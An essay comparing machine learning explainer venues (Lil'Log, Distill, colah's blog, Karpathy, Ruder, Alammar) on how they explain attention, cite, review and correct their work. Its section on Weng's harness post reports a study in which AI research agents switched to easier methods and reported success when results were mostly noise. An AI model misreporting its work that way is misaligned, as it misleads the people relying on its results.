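# Lil'Log compared with Distill, colah's blog and other explainers of machine learning research

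## The writers, their venues and the problem of unexplained research

Lil'Log is the personal technical blog of Lilian Weng, a machine learning researcher at OpenAI. Weng has written it since 2017, and a typical entry is a survey post, a long article that summarises many papers on one subject in an order the author chose. Chris Olah and Jay Alammar, by contrast, usually explain a single idea or model with drawings. Andrej Karpathy tends to build something small in code and write about what happened. Sebastian Ruder also surveys whole subjects, but mostly within natural language processing (NLP), the branch of machine learning that deals with text. Distill was a journal with editors and reviewers. It specialised in interactive articles, whose figures the reader can change to see how a result responds. The five individuals self-publish, which means they put work on their own sites without a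 journal's review. All six venues publish explainers, pieces of writing whose main purpose is to make existing research understandable.

### Research debt

A research paper has to convince specialists that a result is new and correct, usually within a page limit, and its authors can assume that readers know the earlier work. Explainers exist because outsiders have to reconstruct what the paper leaves out. Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), an essay published in Distill's launch week, calls this accumulated burden research debt. The term is modeled on technical debt, which programmers use for code that is quick to write but causes trouble later.

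The debt takes several forms. The most obvious is poor exposition, where nobody has written a good explanation of an important idea, so every newcomer struggles through the same papers. An undigested idea is one that still lacks the right analogies and vocabulary, at least in public. Individual researchers often have a much better version in their heads but no traditional place to publish it. Bad abstractions and notation survive because a field gets used to whichever came first. Noise, meaning the number of papers competing for attention, is as much a problem for experts as for beginners.

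Olah and Carter put the cost in terms of "interpretive labor", the energy that goes into getting an idea from one head into another. A writer can spend more of it so that readers spend less. Suppose *N* researchers all want to understand one another's work. Each explains their own ideas once, at cost *a*, and then has to understand everyone else's, at cost *b* per person. The cost to each researcher therefore grows as

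*a* + *bN*.

As the field grows, the time each researcher spends explaining their own work stays the same, but the time spent understanding everyone else's increases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that explaining takes 10 hours and understanding a colleague takes one. In a group of 10, each member spends 19 hours; in a group of 1,000, each spends 1,009. Now suppose everyone spends 30 hours explaining, and this halves the time readers need. Members of the small group are worse off, at 34.5 hours each, while members of the large group spend only about 530. With these figures, the extra effort breaks even at 41 people and saves each member more time as the group grows beyond that.

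A blog is more lopsided, since one person explains and the readers only read. Olah's average post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves nearly 30 hours in total. This calculation doesn't measure whether readers learn better from the polished version, or whether some of the struggle was useful to them. Olah and Carter are fairly dismissive of the idea that the struggle is useful. They compare learning a field to climbing a mountain where someone could have built a staircase, and think people are wrong to take pride in the climb.

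When research goes unexplained, each researcher follows a narrower area because following everyone takes too much effort, and the field fragments. Olah and Carter propose research distillation as the remedy. They stress that it involves more than polish, because a good explanation often changes the idea, and finding that change can take as much understanding as the original discovery did. For this reason they doubt that a field can hand the work to non-experts or leave it to one textbook author, who would run out of energy long before covering all the ideas.

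This leads to the claim that matters most for the venues below, that explaining deserves credit as research work. Olah and Carter thought plenty of people wanted to do it but lacked a career path, role models and recognition. They thought a more cynical explanation, that researchers gain from looking difficult or keeping competitors uninformed, was real but secondary. Their evidence was their own experience of good researchers, not a survey or count, and Olah conceded in a side note that other fields might differ. A journal that treats explanations as publications should help a good deal if the obstacle is missing support, but it would change little if researchers mostly have no reason to be clear.

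Olah's path fits the first reading, though it is hardly typical. In the 80,000 Hours Podcast episode *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled that the adults around him became supportive only once he had the Thiel Fellowship, a grant of $100,000 for young people pursuing their own projects. *Research Debt* says that Olah benefited a great deal from informal support for explainers, but that such support is too unreliable to build a career on.

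### Six venues

**colah's blog.** Olah wrote most of the technical posts on his site in 2014 and 2015, while moving into research at Google. Each explains one concept with diagrams and informal prose. The most widely read is probably "Understanding LSTM Networks" (August 2015), about long short-term memory networks, which are designed to carry information across long sequences. Other posts cover backpropagation, information theory and the geometry of how a network's layers transform data. He published very few technical posts there after 2015, but added occasional essays, including one in 2020 on whether to go to university. After working at Google and OpenAI, he co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021. He now publishes mainly with its interpretability team, which studies what the internal parts of neural networks compute. The team's articles appear in the Transformer Circuits Thread,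 a website that kept much of Distill's look and features. Most of them report new research, so Olah now mainly presents his own team's results instead of explaining other people's.

**Karpathy's blog.** Andrej Karpathy's posts go back to 2011, when he was a student. His best-known one, "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks", came out in May 2015, three months before Olah's post on LSTMs, and covers closely related networks. The two posts complement each other, since Olah drew the inside of the network, while Karpathy trained one to predict text a character at a time, on sources including Shakespeare and the Linux source code, then printed its output and released the program. "A Recipe for Training Neural Networks" (2019) collects practical advice, evidently learned from his own mistakes. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, led the team behind Tesla's driver-assistance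 vision system, and started an education company, Eureka Labs, in 2024. He still writes, but his output is scattered across long video lectures, teaching code on GitHub, and short opinion pieces on a second blog that he began in 2025. He also still uses the original blog, where in February 2026 he published a guide to "microgpt", a program of about 200 lines that trains and runs a very small language model.

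**Ruder's blog and newsletter.** Sebastian Ruder began his site in 2016, as a doctoral student working on NLP. His representative piece, "An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms" (January 2016), compares the common methods for adjusting a network's weights during training, using a single notation. He also released it as a paper, which many researchers have cited. Of the other five venues, Ruder's blog is the closest to Lil'Log, because its posts also cover a body of literature. Ruder stayed closer to one field, though, and added things a survey post doesn't usually have, such as annual reviews of research highlights and a public repository that tracked the best results on NLP tasks. He has since worked at DeepMind, Google and Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses. In about 2023 his newsletter, *NLP News*, which appears irregularly, replaced the blog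 as his main outlet.

**Distill.** Olah and Shan Carter, a designer of interactive graphics, launched Distill in March 2017 with a group of colleagues from research and visualisation. The journal was part of a larger plan that included a prize for clear explanations and web tools for building articles. Distill gave its articles the features of academic publications, including permanent identifiers and a ready-made citation, so that an explanation could count towards a researcher's record.

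Distill published little. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, lists five papers under *Distill 2017*, in a series that runs from 2016, when Distill put out a few articles before its formal launch, to 2021. Gabriel Goh's "Why Momentum Really Works" is a good example of the interactive articles. It explains momentum, an adjustment to gradient descent that lets each step keep some of the speed of the last, and has sliders that let the reader vary the amount of momentum and watch the path change. Awni Hannun's piece on a method for training speech and handwriting recognisers also explains established work. But *Research Debt* is an argument about how science should work, Carter and Michael Nielsen's article on augmenting human intelligence is closer to a manifesto, and "Feature Visualization", by Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, contains a good deal of original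 experiment. So even in its first full year, Distill was only partly devoted to explaining other people's findings, and original interpretability research took up more of it later. In July 2021 the editors, worn out by volunteer work, announced an indefinite hiatus, but the articles remain online.

**Lil'Log.** Weng modestly describes the blog's contents as "learning notes" in *Welcome to Lil’Log*, the greeting on its front page. Ten posts from January 2023 to May 2025 have estimated reading times of 9 to 45 minutes, averaging just under half an hour. They cover prompt engineering, attacks on language models, video generation, hallucination and the quality of human-labelled data. "LLM Powered Autonomous Agents" (June 2023) is a good example of Weng's method. Weng started from a few demonstration programs that were attracting attention that spring, such as AutoGPT, and sorted the research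 behind them under planning, memory and tool use. Readers need some background. The post on video generation, for example, opens by naming an earlier post on image generation as required reading.

Five of those ten posts date from 2023, as many as Distill published in all of 2017. The comparison is rough, because an interactive article takes far more design and programming than a page of text with figures, and Distill's editors also had to handle other people's submissions. But it gives some idea of how much one person can produce without that extra work.

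Weng has written nearly all of this while working full-time in research. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), she joined OpenAI in about 2018 and worked on Dactyl, a robot hand that learned in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube. She led applied AI research from 2021, and OpenAI's staff profile *The power of continuous learning* (2022) places her in that group. After the release of GPT-4, she took charge of bringing together OpenAI's safety systems team, and she was vice president of research and safety when she left in 2024. Her interest in explaining also gained some recognition in the field when she was invited to speak at "Beyond Static Papers", an ICLR workshop on how machine learning shares scientific understanding (Weng, 2021).

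Weng then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. The blog published no posts between 1 May 2025 and 24 June 2026, almost fourteen months. *刚刚，翁荔博客上新* (2026), a report on the blog's return by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, dates the slowdown to the founding of the company. That is consistent with the number of posts, which fell from four in 2024 to one in 2025. Such a slowdown would be ordinary for a blog with a single author.

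Weng (2026) ended the gap with *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, a post on the finding that a model's training loss falls along a predictable curve as the model, the data and the computing power grow. It reconciled two well-known, conflicting versions of these scaling laws and closed with a simulation of how easily such curves can be fitted badly. Ten days later, on 4 July, Weng (2026) published *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, on harnesses, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory, workflow and permissions, and more broadly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. News broke at the end of that month that Weng was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Huxiu described the role as leading a senior team that supports work across OpenAI's research.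 The survey's author therefore has a professional stake in its subject, which is a reason both to trust the selection of papers and to remember that it is one person's selection.

**Alammar's blog and newsletter.** Jay Alammar has published visual guides since 2016, and he asks less of the reader than any of the others. "The Illustrated Transformer" (June 2018) explains the network design behind modern language models by following a short sentence through the network, with many coloured diagrams and hardly any equations. He later published similar guides to BERT, GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion. Alammar joined Cohere, and in 2024 he and Maarten Grootendorst published a book in the same visual style, *Hands-On Large Language Models*. He now publishes new guides in his newsletter, *Language Models & Co.*, including guides to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and to gpt-oss, OpenAI's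 openly downloadable models (August 2025).

| Venue | Active years | Author or editors | Main form | Assumed reader | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colah's blog | Mainly 2014–2015 | Chris Olah | One concept, explained in diagrams | Newcomer with some calculus | Archive; Olah publishes with Anthropic's interpretability team |
| Karpathy's blog | Since 2011 | Andrej Karpathy | Worked example with code | Programmer | Occasional posts; also videos, code and a second blog |
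| Ruder's blog and newsletter | Since 2016 | Sebastian Ruder | Survey of methods, mostly in NLP | Student or practitioner of NLP | Mainly the newsletter, at irregular intervals |
| Distill | 2016–2021 | Chris Olah, Shan Carter and fellow editors | Interactive article with peer review | Researcher, or patient outsider | On indefinite hiatus; articles online |
| Lil'Log | Since 2017 | Lilian Weng | Survey post | Practitioner who can follow equations | Resumed in June 2026 |
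| Alammar's blog and newsletter | Since 2016 | Jay Alammar | Illustrated walk through one model | Beginner | New guides in the newsletter |

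## How each venue turns papers into an explanation

All of these writers have explained attention, the mechanism at the centre of modern language models, so it is a convenient subject for comparing how they work. Attention is a calculation in which a neural network represents one item, such as a word, as a weighted average of information from other items. In its most common form it computes

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*,

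where the rows of *Q* are queries, one for each item that needs information; the rows of *K* are keys, which describe the items that can supply it; the rows of *V* are values, the information itself; and *d* is the number of entries in each query and key.

Suppose the query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the two keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying the query by each key, entry by entry, and adding the products gives scores of 4 and 0. Since *d* is 4, dividing by √*d* turns these into 2 and 0. Softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12. If the two values are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the output is (8.8, 1.2). Without the division by √*d*, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.02. Scores tend to grow with *d*, and once one item has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores hardly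 affect the output, which makes it hard for the network to learn.

### Comparing the variants

Weng published "Attention? Attention!" on 24 June 2018, a year after the paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer. By then researchers had proposed many versions of attention, and the post mainly compares them. It begins with the problem that led to the first version. Early translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and by the end of a long sentence they had often lost the beginning. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues gave the network a direct connection to every source word, with learned weights. Weng writes this method in equations and uses the same symbols for most of the later ones.

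The most useful part is a pair of tables. One gives six formulas for scoring how well two items match, each with the paper it came from. The other shows what the network compares, such as positions within a single sequence in self-attention. Weng adds that self-attention could in theory use any of the six formulas. Someone who had learned these terms from separate papers could easily have mistaken them for rival methods.

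A year earlier, Ruder's *Deep Learning for NLP Best Practices* (2017) had listed additive, multiplicative, self- and key-value attention together as four variants. The vocabulary was still unsettled. Ruder's formula for self-attention scores each word only against a learned vector, while Weng's definition relates the positions of a sequence to one another. Sorting the terms into two tables is a small example of an explanation improving the idea as well as the wording.

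Weng assumes that readers know what a recurrent network is (one that processes a sequence one step at a time) and can follow matrix notation. The post contains no worked numerical example and little about which variant performs best. In its shared notation, *n* is the length of the input, but Weng also divides by √*n* in the Transformer formula, where the correct quantity is the size of the keys. A reader who followed the formula literally would program the wrong calculation. Weng's much longer "Transformer Family Version 2.0", published in January 2023, opens with a table of symbols.

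Ruder, by contrast, wants to tell people what to do. He writes for readers who already know how neural networks apply to language, and refers everyone else to an introductory paper by Yoav Goldberg. He includes a practice only if at least two groups have independently reported that it helps.

His advice on repetition, a common fault in generated text, shows what this form does well. The remedy is to add up the attention each source word has received and feed the total into the scoring formula, so that the network stops returning to the same words. A further penalty depends on the task. In translation, it pushes each source word's total towards about one. In summarisation, it applies only to repeated attention, presumably because a summary should skip most of its source. A survey organised by mechanism would probably have missed this distinction.

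Advice leaves out most of the reasoning and experimental detail behind it, so readers have to trust the writer's selection. Ruder tries to cite two papers for each practice but doesn't always manage it. His recommendations on word-vector size and network depth for translation rest on a single large comparison by Denny Britz and colleagues. Advice also ages quickly. Ruder's post came out weeks after the Transformer paper, which he mentions as the source of a scaling trick and in a passing remark about using several sets of attention weights. Much of the rest of the post is about getting the best from LSTMs, which Transformers soon displaced.

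### Building up one calculation

Olah and Alammar start from one mechanism and explain it part by part. In *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015), Olah shows the complete diagram of an LSTM and explains its symbols: a line carries a vector, a yellow box is a layer that the network learns, and a pink circle is a simple operation such as addition. He then goes through the diagram again one part at a time, from what the network forgets to what it stores and what it outputs. At each step he uses the same example, a language model that tracks the gender of a sentence's subject to choose the right pronoun. Olah remarks that the equations look intimidating as a set, and he spreads them over several pictures that each introduce one new operation.

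Alammar (2018), in *The Illustrated Transformer*, applies much the same method to attention. He starts with a translation system as a black box, opens it to show a stack of six encoders and six decoders, and then opens one encoder. He calculates attention for the first word of a short sentence in six steps. He creates a query, a key and a value, scores the query against each word's key, divides the scores by 8 (the square root of 64, the size of the keys), applies softmax, multiplies the values by the resulting weights and adds them up. This is the worked example above with longer vectors. Alammar packs the vectors into matrices and gives the formula only after the reader has worked through these steps.

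Alammar says he is writing for people without in-depth knowledge and will oversimplify a bit. Readers still need to know what a vector is and roughly how to multiply matrices. They see where every quantity comes from, which a survey rarely has room to show, but learn almost nothing about earlier forms of attention or the experiments that persuaded researchers to adopt the one he explains.

One of the simplifications in *The Illustrated Transformer* is misleading. Alammar writes that a word will clearly give itself the highest weight, but the formula does not guarantee this, because different learned matrices produce the queries and the keys. His own picture of a trained model shows the word "it" attending mostly to "the animal". That picture explains why attention is useful better than the six steps do, although Alammar admits that it becomes hard to interpret once he draws all the sets of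 weights together.

Olah's LSTM post ended by pointing to attention as the next big step, and a year later *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016) explained it in Distill. The Transformer didn't exist yet, so the article presents attention as an addition to recurrent networks. It uses hardly any equations and centers on how attention makes a network's choices trainable. Training works by measuring how small adjustments change the result, which is difficult when a network has to make an all-or-nothing choice. Attention avoids this problem by choosing everything at once, in different amounts.

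Olah and Carter find this trick in four quite different designs. One network reads from and writes to a memory, another focuses on parts of its input, a third varies how many steps it spends on a problem, and a fourth picks the operations of a small program. In the figures on translation and speech, readers can move the pointer along the output and see which parts of the input had the most weight. This suits attention well because the weights change with every output word, and a static picture would have to show them all at once or pick one set.

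Both this article and Weng's post cover Neural Turing Machines, the design with a memory. Weng gives a formula for each stage in choosing a memory location: matching the contents, mixing in the previous choice, shifting along the memory and sharpening the result. Olah and Carter put the same stages into one annotated diagram, which makes their order and purpose much easier to see, but a programmer would need Weng's formulas. The Distill article is for readers who have some idea of what training a network involves, and it teaches them a general principle rather than listing designs. Olah and Carter guessed that recurrent networks with these additions would be important in the coming years. They were half right, because the Transformer, published nine months later, kept attention but dropped recurrence.

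Code can both explain a calculation and perform it. In *microgpt*, Karpathy presents a 200-line Python program that trains a model on 32,000 names and then uses it to generate new ones. The model has 4,192 adjustable numbers, and each of its queries and keys has four entries, as in the example above. Three lines of the program compute the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum, which is all the arithmetic in that example.

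Karpathy also gives an intuitive example in words. After the model reads the second "m" in "emma", its query might represent a search for recent vowels, and the key of the earlier "e" would match. The example illustrates the role of the three vectors and isn't based on measurements of the trained model.

The code specifies details that a diagram can leave vague. Alammar explains that a decoder has to hide future words and does so by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Karpathy's program doesn't need this step because it reads one letter at a time, so the future keys don't exist yet. But it therefore leaves out parallel processing of many positions, which Alammar calls the Transformer's biggest benefit. Karpathy describes everything missing from the 200 lines as "just efficiency", which is true of the algorithm, but efficiency is much of why the design succeeded. Readers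 need to be comfortable with Python. Karpathy explains the necessary calculus briefly and offers a two-and-a-half-hour video for anyone who finds it hard.

How each explainer handles the division by √*d* shows how much the form affects what a reader learns. Weng explains that it is done because large scores can leave softmax with almost no gradient, the signal that training relies on. Alammar says in parentheses that it makes gradients more stable. Ruder presents it as a remedy for multiplicative attention doing worse than additive attention when the vectors are large. Karpathy includes it in the code without explaining it. It is missing from the Distill article, which came out before researchers adopted it.

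### Reading times, references and figures

Lil'Log posts have changed little in length. Weng's ten posts from January 2021 to September 2022 have estimated reading times of 17 to 42 minutes and average 27. Ten posts from January 2018 to January 2019 average 25 minutes, and the July 2026 post on harnesses is estimated at 28. Some of the older posts have grown since publication. Such estimates usually come from a word count, so they are probably too low for anyone who works through the equations.

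A browser's reading mode estimates 13 to 16 minutes for *Understanding LSTM Networks* and 40 to 51 for *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*. These estimates may count the words in diagram labels and references, so they aren't directly comparable with Weng's. Still, they suggest that a Distill article could be as long as a survey post while covering fewer papers.

The table below shows the number of entries in each post's reference list or, if a post has no list, the number of research works the author names in the text. A figure counts as borrowed if its caption credits someone else's image, and as original otherwise.

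| Post | References | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Weng, harness post (2026) | 35 | 16 with captions, all borrowed |
| Weng, "Attention? Attention!" (2018) | 15 | 21: 14 borrowed, 6 original, 1 borrowed photograph with added markings |
| Ruder, best practices (2017) | 65 | Cover image only, borrowed |
| Olah and Carter, Distill (2016) | 21 | 1 borrowed, 3 redrawn from or based on papers, the rest original |
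| Olah, LSTM post (2015) | No list; 14 works named | No borrowed figures credited |
| Alammar, Transformer post (2018) | No list; 10 papers named | About 17 with captions, none credited to a paper |
| Karpathy, microgpt (2026) | No list | Mainly code and printed output |

By this count, Ruder's post is the densest, with almost twice as many references as the harness post in a shorter text. He can fit them in because a recommendation often needs only a sentence. Weng usually spends a paragraph or more on how a method works, but the harness post still has about five references for every four minutes of reading, compared with about two in the Distill article. One post per venue is a small sample, and counting references doesn't show how much an author explains about each.

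The difference is clearer in the figures. Olah and Alammar design pictures to be the explanation, whereas Weng mostly reuses existing ones. Of the 16 figures in the harness post, 15 come from research papers and one from an OpenAI article. Reusing figures must save a great deal of time, and readers who go on to a paper will recognise its main diagram. But each diagram has its own style and labels, so readers comparing two systems have to work out how the diagrams correspond, even where Weng has made the descriptions consistent. The 2018 post had a few original drawings for the basic ideas, while the harness post explains its basic ideas with text, lists and a table of the tools coding agents use.

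### How the harness post is built

Weng begins with definitions and three common design patterns: automated workflows, files that serve as memory, and helper agents that work in parallel. The main survey follows, then a list of unsolved problems and an appendix of benchmarks. Thirteen of the 35 references are from 2026, and two of those papers appeared the month before her post. She cites 21 of the references as preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. Her account will be the first outside assessment of these papers that many readers see.

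Weng orders the survey by how much of itself a system can change, starting with the instructions given to a model and moving through its context (the material it has to work with), its workflow and the code of the harness to the code that does the improving. Agentic Context Engineering keeps a list of lessons from earlier attempts and updates it by fixed rules. In Meta Context Engineering, a second agent can revise the rules as well. Meta-Harness goes further and has a coding agent rewrite the program that decides what information the model receives. Publication dates play little part in the order. The Self-Taught Optimizer dates from 2023 but comes after several newer systems because it can change more of itself.

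STOP also shows how the post uses mathematics. An improver *I* is a program that takes a solution, a way of scoring it and a language model *M*, and returns a better solution. STOP makes the improver work on itself:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁; *M*),

where *û* is the improver's average score over a set of tasks. Each version of the program therefore tries to write a better version. The notation makes the recursion exact in one line, but someone who doesn't read formulas fluently would probably want a worked example, and Weng doesn't provide one.

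This arrangement is itself an argument, and readers noticed it. The AI newsletter Latent Space reported that people were widely citing the post for presenting recursive self-improvement as a matter of harnesses rather than models rewriting their own weights. Weng predicts this for the near term, but the papers she collects support it only partly, since she chose them for a post about harnesses and left out most work on training.

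She also judges the evidence, most sharply for SIA, a system in which one agent decides whether to improve another agent's harness or its model weights. She calls the direction interesting but the evidence provisional. The agent doing the tasks ran on gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model than the Claude Sonnet 4.6 that supervised it, so some of the improvement could have come from the stronger model passing on its ability rather than from self-improvement. Weng adds that the baselines, the simpler systems used for comparison, were too weak to show how SIA compares with related methods.

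Weng makes a similar criticism of Autodata, which generates training problems. It looks for problems that a strong model can solve and a weak one can't, then trains the weak one on them. She argues that this is closer to transferring ability than creating it unless the strong model improves too. She also points out that STOP's performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so a self-improving structure is of little use if the model inside it isn't good enough.

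Elsewhere she contrasts two papers. The AI Scientist is a system that automates research from the first idea to the finished manuscript, and Weng considers it a strong demonstration. But she warns that producing a paper isn't the same as making a discovery, and then describes a test by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra that used far simpler tools. Human experts picked four research ideas for the full process, and only one led to a completed paper. The models tended to switch to easier methods when the programming became difficult, and to report success when the results were mostly noise.

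Other results get less scrutiny. Weng reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves the code of a coding agent, raised its score on a software benchmark from 20% to 50%. She mentions that it began with a simple harness but doesn't discuss how much of the gain that might explain. A weak starting point leaves many easy improvements to find. She also leaves terms such as Pareto frontier and reinforcement learning undefined here. Experienced readers can allow for a weak starting point themselves, but newcomers, who need Weng's judgement more, would find it hard to tell which of the results she doesn't comment on deserve the same caution as SIA.

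## Citation, review, correction and upkeep

Blogs and journals differ a good deal in whether anyone has checked an explainer's judgement and whether the text has changed since other people cited it. Both matter to readers who depend on that judgement.

### Citation blocks

A paper can cite anything its author can describe in a reference, including a web page. Most machine learning researchers build their reference lists with BibTeX, a program that formats labelled fields such as author, title and year in a journal's style. BibTeX doesn't check whether the work exists or whether anyone reviewed it. A citation block is a finished entry that readers can copy, so they don't have to decide what kind of publication a blog post is.

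*What are Diffusion Models?* (Weng, 2021) provides a typical BibTeX entry. It uses the type "article", which is meant for journal papers and requires a journal name, so Weng puts the blog's web address in that field. Someone skimming a bibliography could easily mistake the result for a journal reference. The entry establishes only who wrote the post, when it first appeared and where to find it.

Distill's block has the same type, but Distill is a real journal, and its entry includes a DOI, a permanent identifier that the publisher registers with a central agency. If an article moves, the publisher can update the registration so that old references keep working. A blog has no such protection, and Lil'Log has moved. Weng's *Lilian's Blog* marks an earlier address as deprecated.

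A DOI identifies a text but doesn't guarantee its quality. Distill gave one to the announcement of its hiatus, where the citation block lists the author as "Team, Editorial", presumably because the software read "Editorial Team" as a first name and a surname. Publication in Distill is better evidence of quality, since most of its articles were peer reviewed, but the journal reserved the right to publish editorials, commentary and invited pieces without review, as long as it marked them clearly.

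The other bloggers have handled citation in different ways. Ruder also released his survey of gradient descent as a paper, which researchers can cite in the usual way. Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* objects to such "proxy papers" because they make more work for the author and split readers' attention. Olah's LSTM post has no citation block, so anyone who cites it has to write the entry. For *The Illustrated Transformer*, the index ML Anthology supplies an entry labelled "Blog post, 2018". The entry's type is "misc", which is for works that fit no other category and is more accurate than "article".

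Scholarly indexes such as Google Scholar can count citations to a blog post from papers' reference lists. If papers cite the same post in different ways, an index may split the post's citations across several records, so a standard citation block probably also makes the count more reliable. A high count suggests that researchers found a post useful, but it is weak evidence that they checked it.

### How Distill reviewed an article

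Distill accepted only complete articles. Authors wrote them as web pages, stored them in a GitHub repository and emailed the editors. An editor took about one to four weeks to decide whether the submission suited the journal. If it did, outside reviewers spent another one to three months assessing it using a standard worksheet.

According to Distill, reviewers considered whether an article advanced discussion in the field, how well it communicated, and whether its general description of the work matched the results. The last check is especially important for an explainer, because a simplification can mislead readers even if every number is right.

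Editors and reviewers discussed articles in GitHub comment threads, and Distill made the repository public on publication, so anyone can still read the reviewers' objections. Readers could report further problems there. If the author didn't address a serious one, Distill could display it in the article's margin. On a personal blog, only the author can add such a note.

Distill also published discussion articles, in which other researchers responded to a debated paper. The editors found that reviewers put far more energy into a review when they thought the paper mattered and expected their comments to count as a scientific contribution.

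Distill warned authors that an article often took more than 100 hours, and its editors spent over 50 hours on some of the early ones, helping with diagrams and prose. Small time savings for many readers could easily make up for those hours across the field, but the work fell to authors and unpaid editors.

### Why the editors stopped

Distill (2021) explained the hiatus in an essay that Olah drafted with Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. The journal's founders had expected institutions to take explanations and interactive articles more seriously once a journal published them. After four years, the editors no longer believed this. They thought open-minded institutions would value good work wherever it appeared, and that Distill hadn't changed the minds of conservative ones.

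They had also come to think that the effort involved and the unusual combination of scientific and design skills required were bigger obstacles than the lack of somewhere to publish. This is a substantial change from *Research Debt*, in which Olah and Carter blamed a lack of support and recognition. It doesn't quite contradict the earlier essay, because researchers may still want credit for explaining things even if a new journal can't give them much. As in 2017, the evidence was the editors' own impression, and four years isn't long for a journal to build a reputation.

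Running a journal also got in the way of mentoring, which the editors considered their largest job behind the scenes. Mentoring helps most at the start of a project, but many submissions reached Distill after the authors had settled the basic structure. An editor might also have to reject an article after spending weeks helping its authors. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship, which would have been fair, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently.

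Critics complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors, and three of the five papers from 2017 did have Olah or Carter as an author. The editors replied that few people care enough about this kind of article to write one, so the writers and the editors were bound to overlap. Some editors had joined only after publishing in Distill. The editors also suspected that satisfied readers far outnumbered the critics.

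Distill's later rule on conflicts of interest is a better answer to a complaint about fairness than the plausible claim that most readers were happy. The rule required an acting editor from outside the team to handle any paper by an editor, and Distill publicly named the acting editor if it published the paper. Even so, the editors held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value, because of how publishing them would look.

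Several Distill volunteers burned out. The editors blamed conflicting goals and standards they couldn't maintain, and admitted that reviewing had become slow and much like an ordinary journal's. They considered finding successors but preferred to preserve Distill as it was.

The editors now recommended self-publication for most work. Authors could ask colleagues for comments first, which the editors thought was often quicker and more useful than formal review, and the field could concentrate its reviewing on important or controversial papers. This suits people who already know the right experts. The editors acknowledged that journal review can help junior researchers who have nobody else to ask, but doubted that it did so very effectively.

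### Corrections by one author

Lil'Log works much as the editors recommended. Weng thanks John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, for feedback and direct edits on her May 2025 post about the time models spend thinking, and Ian Kivlichan for suggestions on a 2024 post about human-labelled data. Many journals would struggle to find reviewers that well qualified. But there is no public record of what either questioned, and Weng was free to ignore their advice.

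Weng records later changes in dated notes at the top of a post. Her post on diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise in small steps, first appeared in July 2021. That September she added a recommendation for a post by Yang Song, one of the researchers behind the method. In August 2022 she added the text-to-image systems GLIDE, unCLIP and Imagen, and four days later she added latent diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image. In April 2024 she added faster ways of generating images and a section on network design. She made this last update a day after publishing her post on video generation, for which the diffusion post is required reading.

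The citation block still gives the date as July 2021, but half of the 20 works in the reference list were published later, three of them in 2023. Someone following up a citation from 2021 will therefore find a different version of the post from the one cited. The notes show roughly what Weng added, but not the earlier wording.

Weng handled her survey of Transformer designs differently. In January 2023 she reorganised the 2020 post, made it about twice as long and published the result as a separate post, *The Transformer Family Version 2.0*. A notice on the old post directs readers to the new one. Keeping the old post makes citations easier to check, because the cited version is still available, but this approach takes much more work than adding a section.

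Thirty Lil'Log posts, from January 2018 to January 2019 and from January 2021 to May 2025, have 34 dated notes between them. Most are about new material, translations or links, and Weng clearly admits a mistake about the research in only one. In July 2019, over a year after publishing "Attention? Attention!", she wrote that she had misused the term "self-attention" when introducing a paper on image captions. The attention in a captioning system relates words to regions of a picture, not to one another. Researchers who learned the term from the post in its first year may never have seen the correction.

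Other mistakes remain after several rounds of updates. The same post still has the wrong divisor in its Transformer formula, although Weng's 2023 survey gives the right one. The diffusion post describes a way of drawing samples by taking many small, partly random steps, with δ for the step size and ε for the random noise. The method becomes exact as δ approaches zero, but the post has ε approaching zero instead, probably because the paper it cites uses ε for the step size. A specialist would spot the error quickly, and a reviewer checking the equations might have too, but a beginner could be confused by it for hours.

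The main risk with a single author like Weng is that an error stays until she notices it or someone tells her, and nobody else can flag it on the page. Upkeep also depends on her having time. None of the eight posts from March 2023 to May 2025 has a dated update, not even the one on autonomous agents, a subject that has changed a lot since then. Still, an author who returns to old posts can keep them useful for years. Weng updated a 2019 survey of language models six times in under three years, adding GPT-3 and other models. Olah and Carter's peer-reviewed article on attention, by contrast, still does not cover the Transformer.

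### Reviewed blog posts at ICLR

ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, has had a track for blog posts since 2022. In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues argued that few researchers keep an active blog because blogging takes a lot of time and earns little recognition. They named Weng as one of the established researchers who do. In their view, a conference track would let people publish a single good post without first building an audience. They also wanted to avoid the 100 hours that a Distill article could take, and preferred clear writing to elaborate graphics.

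ICLR's first *Call For Blogposts* covered only papers from earlier ICLR conferences. By 2024, the call allowed work from any leading venue. The 2026 call invited reviews of past work, new interpretations of known ideas, discussions of problems such as reproducibility, analyses of AI's effects on society, and research ideas that hadn't worked.

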